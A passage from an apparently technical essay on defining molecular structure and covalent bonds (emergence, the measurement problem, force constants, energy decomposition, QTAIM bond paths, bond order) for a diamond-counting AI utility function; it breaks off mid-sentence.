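1. The "resultant" Hamiltonian, the one with five terms above, includes all the physical interactions among a molecule's nuclei and electrons.
2. Isomers share this Hamiltonian, and its solutions are more symmetrical than real molecules.
3. Molecules have definite, less symmetrical structures, which explain how they behave.
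4. Chemists calculate that behaviour from "configurational" Hamiltonians, into which they have already put the structure.

Hendry concludes that structure is something more than the particles' interactions and helps determine how the particles move. Philosophers call this downward causation. He also accepts that a molecule's chemical properties never change without some change in its physical constituents.

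The premises are weaker than they look. Isomers that share a Hamiltonian can still be reducible to quantum mechanics if a molecule's history determines which isomer it is, and Lang and colleagues obtained a structure without assuming one. If structure altered the motion of nuclei and electrons, the full Hamiltonian should give wrong predictions somewhere, but nobody in this debate has produced an example. In *A Philosophical Analysis of the Relation between Chemistry and Quantum Mechanics*, Seifert (2018) argues that Hendry's evidence can also be explained by the way quantum mechanics idealizes the stability and structure of a single molecule.

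Eric Scerri, a philosopher of chemistry, once argued that chemistry had not been reduced to quantum mechanics, because quantum chemists could not derive chemical properties without experimental input. His *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure* (2024) argues that decoherence makes emergence and downward causation redundant. Decoherence occurs when a system in a superposition interacts with its surroundings. Air molecules or light bounce off a left-handed molecule differently from a right-handed one, so the surroundings come to carry a record of its shape. The two possibilities can then no longer interfere in any way that an experiment could practically detect. For molecules in an environment this takes femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). However, both possibilities remain in the combined state of the molecule and its surroundings, so decoherence does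 not explain why there is only one result.

### The measurement problem

Franklin and Seifert argue that this gap is the measurement problem, the general puzzle of how quantum mechanics can yield definite results. They use a formulation by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who listed three statements that cannot all be true:

- The wavefunction specifies all of a system's physical properties.
- It always changes according to a linear equation such as Schrödinger's.
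- Measurements have definite outcomes.

If a molecule starts in a superposition of two structures, the first two statements imply that the measuring device ends up in a superposition too. But chemists always find one structure. Franklin and Seifert conclude that any solution to the measurement problem also removes this argument for strong emergence, and they consider three such solutions.

In the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur, each in its own branch of the wavefunction. Decoherence separates the branches, and each contains a molecule with a definite structure. De Broglie–Bohm theory adds particles that always have positions and whose motion is determined by the wavefunction. In spontaneous collapse theories, the wavefunction occasionally jumps to a narrow range of positions, which is very unlikely for a few thousand particles but almost immediate for 10²³. All three approaches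 account for what chemists observe, but in all three an isolated molecule sometimes lacks the structure that chemists would assign to it.

Critics reply that this leaves too much unexplained. In *Relational Quantum Mechanics, Causal Composition, and Molecular Structure*, Esser reports several objections that Fortin and Lombardi made in 2021, including that an interpretation should explain why interactions make the arrangement of the nuclei definite rather than some other quantity, why only certain arrangements occur, and why they last. Franklin and Seifert attribute the consistent handedness of natural sugars to an asymmetry in the organisms that make them, but that asymmetry also needs explaining. Hendry also finds it implausible that a problem specifically about electrons and nuclei consists only of general puzzles about quantum mechanics.

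Some of this can be answered, because certain arrangements occur and last when they are valleys in the potential energy surface with high barriers around them, and that surface comes from the interactions Hendry has in mind. But Esser is right that physicists have few detailed models of how surroundings shape particular molecules. His own proposal uses relational quantum mechanics, in which every interaction has a definite outcome, but only relative to the systems involved. A molecule may then be in a superposition relative to an outside system, while its nuclei and electrons continually acquire positions relative to one another by interacting.

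Miller accepts Franklin and Seifert's case against Hendry but thinks it also undermines reduction. Reductionists assume that nuclei are parts of molecules, and Miller argues that none of the three solutions supports this. In one version of collapse theory, for instance, particles exist only as momentary "flashes", and a particle in a nucleus flashes at most once in a hundred thousand years, so two neighbouring nuclei would almost never have positions at the same time. On a literal reading, this would reduce the diamond score to zero, because the score adds up the time atoms spend next to each other.

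Miller's case against de Broglie–Bohm theory is less convincing. He cites an experiment in which particles departed from classical paths by millimetres, far more than the width of a molecule, but those particles were photons in an apparatus also much larger than a molecule. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles are found where the wavefunction makes them likely to be, so a nucleus in a stable molecule is found close to its usual distance from its neighbours.

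If isolated molecules often lack a structure, chemists may have misunderstood what kind of property structure is. In *Reframing the Reduction-Emergence Debate around Chemistry*, Seifert considers two alternatives without choosing between them. Structure may be relational, existing only when a molecule interacts with something else, just as a man alone in a room is neither polite nor rude. Or it may be a disposition to show one of several structures under the right conditions, which an isolated molecule has in the way that an unbroken glass is fragile. Hendry's argument fails on either account, because it assumes that an isolated molecule has a definite structure for physics to explain.

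### How far the problem reaches an ordinary diamond

A diamond in a ring is never isolated, because air and light constantly strike it. It also contains about 10²² atoms, enough for collapse theories to predict a definite arrangement almost at once. As the 2026 blog post notes, physicists routinely measure the probability distribution of nuclear positions in crystals by scattering X-rays, neutrons or electrons from them. The distribution peaks at each atom's position, and the width of each peak shows how much the atom moves. In diamond, each nucleus strays by roughly 0.04 ångström in any given direction, while its nearest neighbours are 1.54 ångström away, so there is almost no ambiguity about which atoms are its neighbours.

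Experiments that put large molecules into superpositions don't change this. Franklin and Seifert cite one from 2019 with molecules of more than 25,000 atomic mass units. In that experiment, each molecule as a whole was in a superposition of different locations, so the same atoms were neighbours in each location.

The philosophical positions still have different consequences for how the agent should represent its goal:

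| View | Arrangement of an ordinary diamond | Arrangement of an isolated molecule | What the diamond goal would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence (Hendry) | Definite | Definite | Structure as an additional fact in the world model |
| Many worlds | Definite in each branch | Often indefinite | A way to weight the branches |
| De Broglie–Bohm | Definite | Particles have positions, but not always a chemist's structure | Particle positions as well as a wavefunction |
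| Spontaneous collapse | Definite almost at once | Often indefinite | A score for states that have not collapsed |
| Relational quantum mechanics (Esser) | Definite relative to whatever interacts with it | Indefinite from outside | A choice of perspective |
| Structure as a relation | Definite | None | A decision on whether isolated carbon can count |
| Structure as a disposition | Definite | A range of possible structures | A decision on whether a mere disposition counts |
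| Molecules without nuclei as parts (Miller) | Definite, but not an arrangement of nuclei | Not an arrangement of nuclei | A definition of carbon that doesn't count protons |

Most of these views would lead the agent to the same count for a diamond in a ring. They differ mainly over cold, isolated clusters of atoms, which are not found in jewellery but which a powerful agent could make.

### Counting bonds in a superposition

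Suppose the agent has a bond criterion and must score a state with no single arrangement. Let N(R) be the number of carbon nuclei with exactly four bonded carbon neighbours when the nuclei are at positions R and the electrons are in the corresponding state. Let ρ(R) be the probability density for finding the nuclei there. The obvious score at any moment is the average

⟨N⟩ = ∫ ρ(R) N(R) dR

Adding this up over time gives the score for a whole history, if we ignore the small differences between moving clocks. This is one way to make Yudkowsky's remark about "measure" precise, using the positions of the nuclei to divide the state into arrangements.

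The agent must count suitable atoms within each arrangement before it averages over arrangements. In an energy eigenstate of neopentane, the five carbon nuclei are interchangeable if they are the same isotope, so each is equally likely to be in the centre. The molecule has four carbon–carbon bonds with two ends each, so each nucleus has an average of 8/5 = 1.6 carbon neighbours. Pentane also has four carbon–carbon bonds, so its average is the same. An agent that averaged first would find no diamond in either molecule and no difference between them. If it counts first, it finds one carbon atom with four carbon neighbours in every likely arrangement of neopentane and none in pentane.

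Suppose that a molecule is in a superposition, with probability p of being neopentane and otherwise pentane. The weighted score is p. The designers might prefer a threshold, so that the atom counts in full if p is above 0.9 and not at all otherwise. This would give the agent strange incentives. If p is 0.5, the isolated molecule scores 0. But if the agent uses light to measure which isomer it is, the molecule has an even chance of scoring 1, so measuring it raises the expected score to 0.5. If p is 0.95, the molecule already scores 1 and measuring it lowers the expected score to 0.95, so the agent would have a reason to keep light away from it.

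A threshold for the whole arrangement would be worse. If each of 10²² atoms had a one-in-a-trillion chance of having a broken bond at a given moment, the probability that all the bonds were intact would be about e^(−10¹⁰). This is effectively zero, so the agent would not recognize even a flawless diamond as diamond.

If an agent weights scores by probability, its expected score is p whether or not it looks. The expected score is also the same under the three solutions to the measurement problem that Franklin and Seifert discuss, provided that branch weights in the many-worlds interpretation can serve as probabilities, which some philosophers dispute. Such an agent could therefore pursue the goal without first solving the measurement problem.

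### Why reduction would not choose a bond criterion

N(R) contains a bond criterion, which the debate about structure does not supply. In D₃⁺, for example, two electrons hold together three nuclei arranged in a triangle. Lewis's rule of one shared pair per bond gives only one bond for the three equal sides. One criterion might count all three sides as bonds, while another might treat the electrons as binding the whole group and no particular pair.

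The choice between criteria for bonding stays open even if all of chemistry reduces to physics. Suppose two criteria, B₁ and B₂, each determine a list of bonded pairs from the physical state. If bonds in the sense of B₁ reduce to physics, so do bonds in the sense of B₂, even where the lists differ. A successful reduction would show that each list has a physical basis, but not which list chemists mean by "bonded".

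Both sides of the debate largely set this question aside. Franklin and Seifert include the number and types of bonds in a molecule's structure, but do not discuss which properties a complete description needs. Lombardi and colleagues consider only the atoms' positions, and say in a footnote that the obstacles to explaining bonds in quantum terms are "even stronger".

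## Bonds defined by energy and force

An agent that knows where every nucleus is still needs a criterion for which atoms are bonded. One family of criteria treats two atoms as bonded if it takes energy to pull them apart. This idea is about as old as the word "bond", which Sutcliffe (1996), in *The Development of the Idea of a Chemical Bond*, traces to an 1866 article by the English chemist Edward Frankland. Frankland denied that he meant any material connection and thought the tie between atoms was more like whatever connects the members of the solar system.

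### The official definition

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, or IUPAC, sets the standard vocabulary of chemistry. Kozuch (2024), in *Do we know the chemical bond?*, splits its definition of a chemical bond into three parts:

- A bond exists between two atoms or groups of atoms when the forces between them produce a "stable independent molecular entity".
- Its main characteristic is a region between the nuclei that lets the atoms lower their potential energy a lot by contracting, while their kinetic energy rises only a little.
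- The term covers ionic bonds and even the weak attraction that joins two oxygen molecules into O₄, as well as covalent bonds.

The opening part of the definition comes closest to a bond criterion, but it doesn't yield a list of bonded atom pairs, because stability is a property of the whole entity and the bond may join groups of atoms. For example, the two oxygen molecules in O₄ count as bonded to each other, but the definition doesn't determine which atom of one is bonded to which atom of the other. Another current entry, IUPAC's *bond* (2025), requires enough stability to make it "convenient for the chemist" to treat the result as a molecular species. An agent could apply that test only if it had a good model of what chemists find convenient.

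The diamond goal specifies covalent bonds, a narrower category than chemical bonds in general. IUPAC's definition of *covalent bond* (2025) requires a region of "relatively high" electron density between the nuclei that arises at least partly from shared electrons and produces an attractive force and a characteristic distance. The definition doesn't give a minimum for the density or the force.

### From force to stiffness

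In the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, the energy E of two atoms depends only on the distance r between them. For a typical bond, the curve is flat at large distances, dips to a minimum at the usual bond length rₑ, and rises steeply when the atoms come closer than that. The force is the downhill slope of the curve:

F(r) = −dE/dr

At the minimum the slope is zero, so there is no net force between two bonded atoms at their usual distance. If there were, they would move. Read literally, a force criterion would find no bonds in a motionless diamond. Many chemists therefore use the force constant, which measures how strongly the pair resists a small stretch when all the other atoms are free to adjust:

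f = d²E/dr² at r = rₑ

Kozuch gives a force constant f of around 400 newtons per metre for a carbon–carbon single bond and about 2,300 for the triple bond in N₂, one of the strongest bonds known. Non-covalent attractions usually have values below 100. A small stretch x requires energy ½fx², so lengthening the carbon–carbon bond by 0.1 ångström takes about 0.12 electronvolts (eV), compared with about 0.7 eV for the N₂ bond.

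The force constant describes a molecule at rest, but the agent also has to score atoms that vibrate and bonds that it is stretching. A common approximation to the energy curve is the Morse function, E(r) = D(1 − e^(−a(r − rₑ)))², where D is the energy needed to separate the atoms and a sets the width of the dip. With f = 400 newtons per metre and D a little under 4 eV, the curvature falls to zero when the bond is stretched by about 0.4 ångström, which is also where the attraction between the atoms is strongest. Beyond that, the curvature is negative. A criterion that required positive curvature would therefore count the bond as broken at the point of strongest attraction. Requiring an attractive force instead would reject any bond that a vibration had slightly compressed.

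### Pairs that resist separation

The main difficulty is that the test counts too many pairs of atoms as bonded. A stable molecule is at a minimum of energy with respect to any change in its shape, so pulling any two of its atoms apart, even atoms at opposite ends, raises the energy and creates a force that draws them back. By this standard, every atom in a diamond is bonded to every other, so none has exactly four bonds.

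Kozuch illustrates the problem with ethene, C₂H₄, in which two joined carbon atoms carry two hydrogen atoms each. Moving two hydrogens on different carbons further apart takes energy, but chemists would not draw a bond between them. Applying the test only to atoms that are already connected would avoid this, but Kozuch rejects that as circular, because the test was supposed to establish which atoms are connected.

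Another repair is to remove the rest of the molecule and check whether the pair still attracts. Kozuch replaces the ethene hydrogens with two H₂ molecules, which repel each other at that distance, so the pair no longer counts as bonded. This is the right answer, but it depends on the choice of model. Two bare hydrogen atoms with opposite spins would attract each other strongly and form H₂. Whole H₂ molecules are appropriate because each hydrogen in ethene already shares its electron with a carbon atom, so one must already know some of the bonds to choose the model.

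The same repair gives a clear result for a cage-shaped molecule in which two silicon–hydrogen groups point at each other and their hydrogens are pressed together in the middle. Separating these hydrogens takes considerable force, but only because the cage blocks them from moving apart. When Kozuch replaces the cage with two free silane molecules (SiH₄) in the same orientation, the molecules move apart. Some methods of analysis find a weak attraction between the caged hydrogens, but a much larger repulsion outweighs it.

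Two hydrogen bonds hold the DNA bases adenine and thymine together, each a weak attraction between a hydrogen atom on one base and a nitrogen or oxygen atom on the other. In Kozuch's calculation, rotating the bases breaks the bond to nitrogen. Without that constraint, the distance between the hydrogen and oxygen in the other bond grows from 1.94 to 2.02 ångströms. These two atoms had been repelling each other at the original distance, and the bond to nitrogen had held them there. Chemists nevertheless regard both as genuine hydrogen bonds.

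So anyone who uses a model system must also choose the distance at which to test it. An undisputed hydrogen bond fails the test if the freed atoms have to attract at their original distance. It passes if they may settle at any distance, but so do almost any two molecules, since nearly all of them attract weakly at some range.

The official definition of a bond sets no lower limit on strength, so it is hard to see why the helium dimer, He₂, should not count. Kozuch describes it as 25,000 times weaker than a pair of benzene molecules, which are themselves only loosely attached. Requiring a force constant of at least 100 newtons per metre would exclude He₂ and keep ordinary carbon–carbon bonds, but it would also exclude Li₂, in which two lithium atoms share a pair of electrons but have a force constant of only about 25. Nothing in the energy curve marks one value as the boundary, yet the choice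 of threshold determines how far the agent can weaken a bond before it stops counting.

Matta (2026), in *The Great Chicken-and-Egg of Chemistry*, finds a related circularity in how chemists explain stability. They calculate the arrangement at which the forces vanish, assign bonds to it, and then cite those bonds as the reason it is stable. Matta argues that a bond is a descriptor calculated from the quantum state, and that nobody can change the bond without changing the state. This is a good objection to treating bonds as causes, but it doesn't undermine the diamond goal, because a utility function needs only a descriptor that it can calculate. The failed repairs are a more serious problem because they require the list of bonds as an input.

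### The energy of a bond in diamond

A criterion could instead require a minimum bond energy, but that energy depends on the reference state, which is the condition of the separated pieces used for comparison.

Separating diamond into free carbon atoms takes about 7.4 eV per atom, its cohesive energy. Each atom has four bonds and each bond joins two atoms, so there are two bonds per atom, or about 3.7 eV per bond. This assumes that only nearest neighbours are bonded. Each atom also has twelve next-nearest neighbours, about 2.5 ångströms away. Counting these as well would give eight pairs per atom, averaging about 0.9 eV each. The cohesive energy is the same either way, so it doesn't determine which pairs count as bonded.

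The 3.7 eV is also measured from free atoms in their ground state. A carbon atom in that state has two unpaired outer electrons, but it needs four to form four shared pairs. Raising it to the lowest state with four unpaired electrons takes about 4.2 eV. Measured from atoms in that state, the cohesive energy is 11.6 eV per atom, or 5.8 eV per bond. This is still not the arrangement found in diamond, because the four unpaired spins all point the same way, whereas in diamond each electron pairs with one from a neighbour. A free atom cannot stay in the diamond arrangement, but chemists estimate that it would be 6 to 7 eV above the ground state, which makes the bond energy roughly 7 eV.

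All these figures describe the same crystal. A 5 eV threshold would exclude diamond if the agent started from ground-state atoms and include it if the agent started from prepared atoms.

### Splitting a bond's energy into steps

Energy decomposition analysis makes the choice of reference state explicit. A chemist divides a molecule into fragments and calculates the energy of a series of intermediate states between the separate fragments and the finished molecule. In the version that Levine and Head-Gordon (2020), in *Clarifying the quantum mechanical origin of the covalent chemical bond*, use for single bonds, the steps are:

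1. **Preparation.** Distort each fragment into the shape and electronic arrangement it will have in the molecule.
2. **Covalent coupling.** Bring the fragments together with their orbitals (one-electron functions) unchanged, and let their wavefunctions interfere.
3. **Contraction.** Let the orbitals shrink towards the nuclei.
4. **Polarization and charge transfer.** Let the orbitals change shape and electrons move between fragments.

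The changes add up to the total interaction energy. The table lists the results for H₂ and the two-atom molecule CH in kilocalories per mole (23 kcal/mol is about 1 eV per bond).

| Step | H₂: total energy | H₂: kinetic energy | CH: total energy | CH: kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0.0 | 0.0 | +16.4 | −17.2 |
| Covalent coupling | −66.0 | −97.0 | −16.9 | −93.1 |
| Contraction | −20.9 | +182.6 | −19.6 | +124.3 |
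| Polarization and charge transfer | −8.4 | +17.8 | −32.1 | +72.5 |

The bond energy of CH is 52 kilocalories per mole relative to free atoms and 69 relative to atoms prepared for bonding. Covalent coupling accounts for more than two thirds of the binding energy in H₂, but only a quarter of the 69 kilocalories per mole in CH. The intermediate states in this breakdown are valid wavefunctions, but the molecule need not pass through them as it forms. A different sequence of steps would divide the same total differently.

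### Whether kinetic or potential energy causes bonding

Chemists have disagreed for decades about why sharing electrons lowers the energy at all. Both sides accept the virial theorem, which relates the changes in total energy (ΔE), kinetic energy (ΔT) and potential energy (ΔV) when atoms combine. At the equilibrium distance,

ΔT = −ΔE and ΔV = 2ΔE

Since ΔE is negative for a bound molecule, the kinetic energy has risen and the potential energy has fallen by twice as much. A rise half the size of the fall is hard to reconcile with IUPAC's "only a small increase". The physicist John Slater and the chemist Richard Bader accepted the electrical explanation, in which electrons gather between the nuclei and are attracted from both sides. Hans Hellmann and later Klaus Ruedenberg argued that the decisive step is a fall in kinetic energy, because an electron that can spread over two atoms is less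 confined. The orbitals then contract, which raises the kinetic energy above its starting value. The figures for H₂ in the table fit their account well.

Levine and Head-Gordon found that the drop in kinetic energy seen when hydrogen atoms bond does not carry over to carbon. When they joined two ethyl radicals (C₂H₅) to form butane, covalent coupling lowered the total energy but raised the kinetic energy substantially at the equilibrium distance. It lowered the kinetic energy only when the carbon atoms were more than about 1.85 ångströms apart. They attribute the rise to the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents the bonding electrons from sharing a state with other electrons of the same spin. Close to the other fragment, the bonding electrons overlap with its inner electrons and its other electron pairs, so their wavefunction has to change more sharply from place to place, which raises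 their kinetic energy. In support of this, covalent coupling lowers the kinetic energy by 97 kilocalories per mole in H₂, which has no inner electrons, but by less than 1 in LiH, where lithium has an inner pair.

Ruedenberg's group and George Bacskay report the opposite for heavier atoms, and Bacskay's examples include butane. According to Levine and Head-Gordon, neither side is mistaken, because the two sides use different reference points. Levine and Head-Gordon compare the molecule with real fragments, whereas Ruedenberg's group compares it with "quasi-atoms" constructed from the finished molecule's wavefunction. In a later paper, *Chemical bonding and the role of node-induced electron confinement*, Sterling, Levine and colleagues also attribute the conflict to interpretation. They prevented contraction by keeping the orbitals as they are in the separated atoms. For Li₂ this still gave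 about 70 percent of the binding energy, and the kinetic energy was higher than in the separate atoms. Levine and Head-Gordon both co-wrote this paper, so it is not a neutral assessment. But the lithium result makes it hard to maintain that falling kinetic energy drives every covalent bond, at least when the comparison starts from real atoms.

*Interpreting the variations in the kinetic and potential energies* takes a middle position, that both kinds of energy fall at some stage and both contribute. The 2022 paper describes kinetic energy falling while the atoms are far apart, with potential energy taking over as they approach equilibrium. This sequence is very general. *Pauli exclusion as a necessary condition* (2026) uses the form of the virial theorem that holds at any distance R,

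ΔT = −ΔE − R · dΔE/dR

If the attraction at long range is ΔE = C/Rⁿ, this gives ΔT = (n − 1)ΔE. Two helium atoms, the weakest pair in Kozuch's list, attract with n = 6, so at long range their kinetic energy falls by five times as much as their total energy. As in a covalent bond, the kinetic energy then rises and is above its starting value by the time the atoms reach the energy minimum.

The dispute has little effect on which atoms count as bonded. Everyone involved agrees that neighbouring carbon atoms in butane are bonded, and they start their calculations from that pair. The dispute would matter only if someone used the mechanism as a criterion for bonding. For example, if the agent counted two atoms as bonded only when sharing electrons lowered their kinetic energy, it might find bonds throughout diamond using Ruedenberg's method and none using Levine and Head-Gordon's.

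A better candidate is the lowering of total energy by interference between wavefunctions, which both sides accept. Levine and Head-Gordon hold that fragments whose electrons are all paired cannot form a covalent bond with each other, which would exclude He₂ without a threshold. However, their method needs two separate fragments. Cutting the central bond of butane produces them, but cutting one bond in a diamond does not, because other chains of atoms still connect the two atoms. To use the method on diamond, a chemist would have to replace the crystal with a small molecule and decide which of the crystal's bonds to keep in it.

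## Bonds defined by electron density and by orbitals

Energy criteria tend to need a list of bonds or a division into fragments before they can identify bonds, but a criterion based on electron density needs neither. The density has a single value at each point in space, and crystallographers can measure it by scattering X-rays from a crystal. If the shape of the density showed which atoms are bonded, an agent could identify the bonds in a diamond from its physical state alone.

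The shape of the electron density looks promising as a way to define bonds. Kozuch plots surfaces that enclose different fractions of the electrons in phenanthrene (C₁₄H₁₀), a flat molecule of three fused carbon rings. At 60 percent, the surface consists of separate balls at the nuclei. At 70 percent, the balls begin to join in pairs, and at 80 and 90 percent, the surface matches a chemist's drawing of the molecule. At 99 percent, the separate bonds are becoming hard to make out.

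A list of bonds taken from these pictures would depend on the choice of surface. The Canadian chemist Richard Bader developed the quantum theory of atoms in molecules (QTAIM), which avoids this choice.

### Atoms and bond paths

The method uses the gradient of the density, ∇ρ, which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Anyone who kept moving in that direction would almost always end up at a nucleus. Bader defines an atom as a nucleus together with all the points from which the climb ends there. No uphill path crosses the boundary between two atoms, so at every point on it

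∇ρ(r) · n(r) = 0

where n is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Bader calls this a zero-flux surface.

At some points the gradient is zero. Matta and Boyd (2007), in *An Introduction to the Quantum Theory of Atoms in Molecules*, classify these critical points by whether the density is at a maximum or a minimum along each of three perpendicular directions:

| Critical point | Directions with a maximum | Directions with a minimum | Where it occurs |
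|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 3 | 0 | At a nucleus |
| Bond | 2 | 1 | Between two neighbouring atoms |
| Ring | 1 | 2 | Inside a ring of atoms |
| Cage | 0 | 3 | Inside a cage of atoms |

A bond critical point is like a mountain pass in the electron density. The density rises from it along two paths, one to each of two nuclei. Together these paths form a bond path, where the density is higher than on any neighboring line.

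The number of nuclear critical points minus bond points plus ring points minus cage points always equals 1 for a molecule and 0 for each repeating unit of an infinite crystal. Cubane has 16 nuclei, 20 bonds, 6 rings and 1 cage, and 16 − 20 + 6 − 1 = 1. The repeating unit of diamond has 2 nuclei, 4 bond points, 4 ring points and 2 cage points, and 2 − 4 + 4 − 2 = 0. Each carbon atom in diamond has bond paths only to its four nearest neighbours. For an undisturbed diamond, Bader's method therefore gives the same list of bonds a chemist would give, which the force test could not do.

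The method also gives each atom its own energy. Physicists have two formulas for the kinetic energy per unit volume, K and G, and the two differ by a term that depends on the curvature of the density:

K(r) = G(r) − (ħ²/4m) ∇²ρ(r)

K and G usually give different totals over an arbitrary piece of a molecule, so the piece has no definite kinetic energy. The total of the last term over any region is a constant times the flow of ∇ρ through the region's surface. But if the surface is zero-flux, this total is zero and the two formulas agree. In a molecule at equilibrium, each atom's energy is then the negative of its kinetic energy, and the atoms' energies add up to the energy of the molecule.

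Bader (2009), in *QTAIM*, concludes that the atom, not the bond, is the primary unit of structure. The mathematics doesn't require this, because any bundle of uphill paths also has sides that no path crosses. Wilson and Eberhart (2018), in *The Quantum Theory of Atoms in Molecules in Condensed Charge Density Space*, use such bundles to divide the density into "bond bundles". They find that the peaks in their map of the bundles usually correspond to bond paths. The same boundary condition therefore allows a division into either atoms or bonds, and the two need not match perfectly.

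### Paths between atoms that repel

In phenanthrene, a bond path connects two hydrogen atoms that face each other across a notch in the molecule, although chemists don't normally draw a bond between them. We can't use the counting rule to tell whether the path belongs there, because the rule holds either way. Without the path, phenanthrene has 24 nuclei, 26 bonds and 3 rings, and 24 − 26 + 3 = 1. The path adds one to the bond count and closes a fourth ring, and 24 − 27 + 4 = 1.

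Kozuch considers the path an artefact, because merely overlaying two atomic densities produces a critical point. Suppose each atom has a spherical density f(r) that falls off exponentially with the distance r from its nucleus, and the two densities are added without letting the atoms affect each other. The two gradients cancel at the midpoint. The curvature there is 2f″(r) along the line between the nuclei, which is positive for an exponential, and 2f′(r)/r perpendicular to it, which is negative because f is falling. The midpoint is therefore a minimum along the line and a maximum in the two perpendicular directions. This is true however far apart the atoms are, so the critical point is not evidence of an interaction.

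Bader's followers have a partial answer. Matta and Boyd reserve the term "bond path" for molecules at equilibrium, where no net force acts on any nucleus, and otherwise call the line an atomic interaction line. This excludes two noble-gas atoms pushed together, but not the line in phenanthrene, which is at equilibrium. The restriction would also be a problem for an agent that scores its goal at every moment. The atoms in a diamond vibrate, so forces act on them at almost every instant, and on a strict reading the diamond would hardly ever contain a bond. The agent would have to use the atoms' average positions or accept interaction lines as bonds.

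Matta uses biphenyl, two benzene rings joined by a single bond, to argue that the paths between hydrogen atoms are real bonding. The rings are normally twisted, and textbooks explain this by repulsion between hydrogen atoms that would be close together if the molecule were flat. According to Bader's atomic energies, flattening the molecule lowers the energy of each of these four hydrogens by about 8 kilocalories per mole, but raises the energy of each of the two carbons that join the rings by about 22. The net change is a rise of about 12 kilocalories per mole, before counting smaller changes in the other atoms, so the flat molecule can be less stable even though its hydrogens are more stable. This shows that Bader's theory is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the theory, because the atomic energies depend on Bader's way of dividing the molecule.

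Noble-gas atoms inside carbon cages provide a more independent test. *Bader’s Topological Bond Path Does Not Necessarily Indicate Stabilizing Interaction* (Jabłoński, 2023) reviews three decades of such calculations. A helium atom inside cubane has eight bond paths to the surrounding carbon atoms, and a noble-gas atom inside C₆₀, a hollow ball of sixty carbon atoms, can have sixty. These numbers seem to reflect the cage's symmetry. Helium inside adamantane, a cage whose ten carbon atoms are arranged as in diamond, has more energy than the two have apart. When Poater and colleagues removed one side of the cage in a calculation, the helium escaped.

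Jabłoński starts with noble-gas atoms inside cages that have openings and lets the whole structure relax. In an earlier series, most of the atoms moved out. Only helium stayed in, and even it would have had less energy outside. The 2023 paper repeats the test with 24 combinations of atom and larger cage. These tests are strong evidence that a bond path need not mark an attraction, because their results don't depend on how one divides the energy among atoms.

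None of these examples changes a diamond score, because a path between two hydrogens, or from carbon to helium, doesn't affect how many carbon neighbours an atom has. An unwanted path between two carbon atoms could change the score, because an atom with a fifth carbon neighbour no longer counts towards it.

### Whether a bond path is a bond

According to Jabłoński, Bader at first treated bond paths as identifying chemical bonds. After the counterexamples accumulated, he wrote that "bond paths are not chemical bonds". Matta adds that Bader preferred the word "bonding" to "bond", because the path indicates an interaction and not a rod between two atoms.

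Others still treat the bond path as a sign of bonding. Matta and Boyd call it a universal indicator of bonding, weak or strong. *BondMatcher* (2025), a study of the stability of hydrogen bonds, explains the theory by saying that a bond path links the nuclei of chemically bonded atoms. In *Chemistry cannot all be reduced to physics, argues Philip Ball*, Ball points out that the helium dimer would count as chemically bonded by this criterion, and thinks we should take seriously Bader's question of why it shouldn't.

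*Are there missing bond paths in Trimethylenemethane-Iron-tri-carbonyl [(CO)3Fe-(C4H6)] complex?* (2013) goes furthest in the other direction. It examines a compound that lacks bond paths where most chemists would assume a bond. The paper argues that this is not a failure of the theory, because the theory was never meant to recognize chemical bonds. It proposes calling atoms linked by a path "neighbouring" atoms.

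This defence protects the theory from both false positives and false negatives, but the theory then only lists neighbouring atoms, and a separate criterion has to determine which of them are covalently bonded. One candidate is the electron density at the bond critical point. Matta and Boyd report that it is generally above 0.20 electrons per cubic bohr for covalent bonds, and below 0.10 for ionic bonds, hydrogen bonds and contacts between hydrogen atoms. Another candidate is the sum of the density's three curvatures at that point, ∇²ρ, which is about −1.1 for a typical carbon–hydrogen bond and +0.03 for a typical hydrogen bond. In strongly polar bonds, such as carbon–fluorine, this sum can be positive or negative.

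The electron density reveals little about ionic bonds, such as the one in the salt molecule NaF. The two atoms attract each other strongly and the molecule has a bond critical point, but in Kozuch's plot the surfaces around the atoms don't touch even when they enclose 99 percent of the electrons. Kozuch concludes that the density approach is excellent only for covalent bonds. A criterion that leaves out NaF is arguably right for the diamond goal, which concerns only covalent bonds, though the omission would be a serious limitation in a general theory of bonding.

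A graded version exists for carbon. Bader, See and colleagues (1983), in *Description of Conjugation and Hyperconjugation in Terms of Electron Distributions*, described carbon–carbon bonds by the density at the bond critical point, ρ_b. Matta and Boyd give a formula of this type for the 21 carbon–carbon bonds in the hormone estrone, in which δ is roughly the number of shared electron pairs:

δ = exp[4.7427 (ρ_b − 0.2538)]

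The formula fits the data for ordinary bonds well, and a density of 0.2538 corresponds to one shared pair. But it doesn't work for broken bonds. A density of zero gives δ = 0.30, so by this formula two atoms would still have almost a third of a bond after an agent had pulled them completely apart.

### Counting bonding and antibonding electrons

The other main approach starts from one-electron orbitals. When two hydrogen atoms approach, their orbitals s_A and s_B can combine in two ways (leaving out constants that set the overall size):

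σ = s_A + s_B  and  σ* = s_A − s_B

The density of an electron in one of these orbitals is the orbital's square, which is s_A² + s_B² plus or minus 2s_As_B. In σ, the last term adds density between the nuclei, so chemists call the orbital bonding. In σ*, it removes density there, and the orbital is antibonding. Each orbital holds up to two electrons, with opposite spins. The bond order is

(electrons in bonding orbitals − electrons in antibonding orbitals) / 2

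The bond order is 1 for H₂, whose two electrons are both in the bonding orbital σ. It is also 1 for Li₂, and it is 3 for carbon monoxide. Two helium atoms have a bond order of 0 because their four electrons fill both σ and the antibonding orbital σ*. Bond order therefore separates He₂ from Li₂ without requiring a minimum strength, unlike the force constant. If every bond path counts as a bond, bond order contradicts the density criterion, since He₂ has a bond path, and the two criteria give different lists of bonds for the same quantum state.

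The count works less well in larger molecules. The orbitals that most programs produce, called canonical orbitals, usually spread over the whole molecule. Kozuch shows examples from porphyrin, a large ring-shaped molecule, and notes that a single orbital can be bonding between one pair of atoms, antibonding between another and neither for the rest. One can still calculate bond orders from the full set of orbitals, but no orbital corresponds to a particular bond.

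This is the molecular-orbital method. The older valence-bond method starts instead from pairs of electrons on neighbouring atoms. The difference is easiest to see in H₂. Leaving out spin, the simplest valence-bond wavefunction for electrons 1 and 2 is

s_A(1)s_B(2) + s_B(1)s_A(2)

so there is always one electron on each atom. The molecular-orbital wavefunction puts both electrons in σ, and multiplying it out gives

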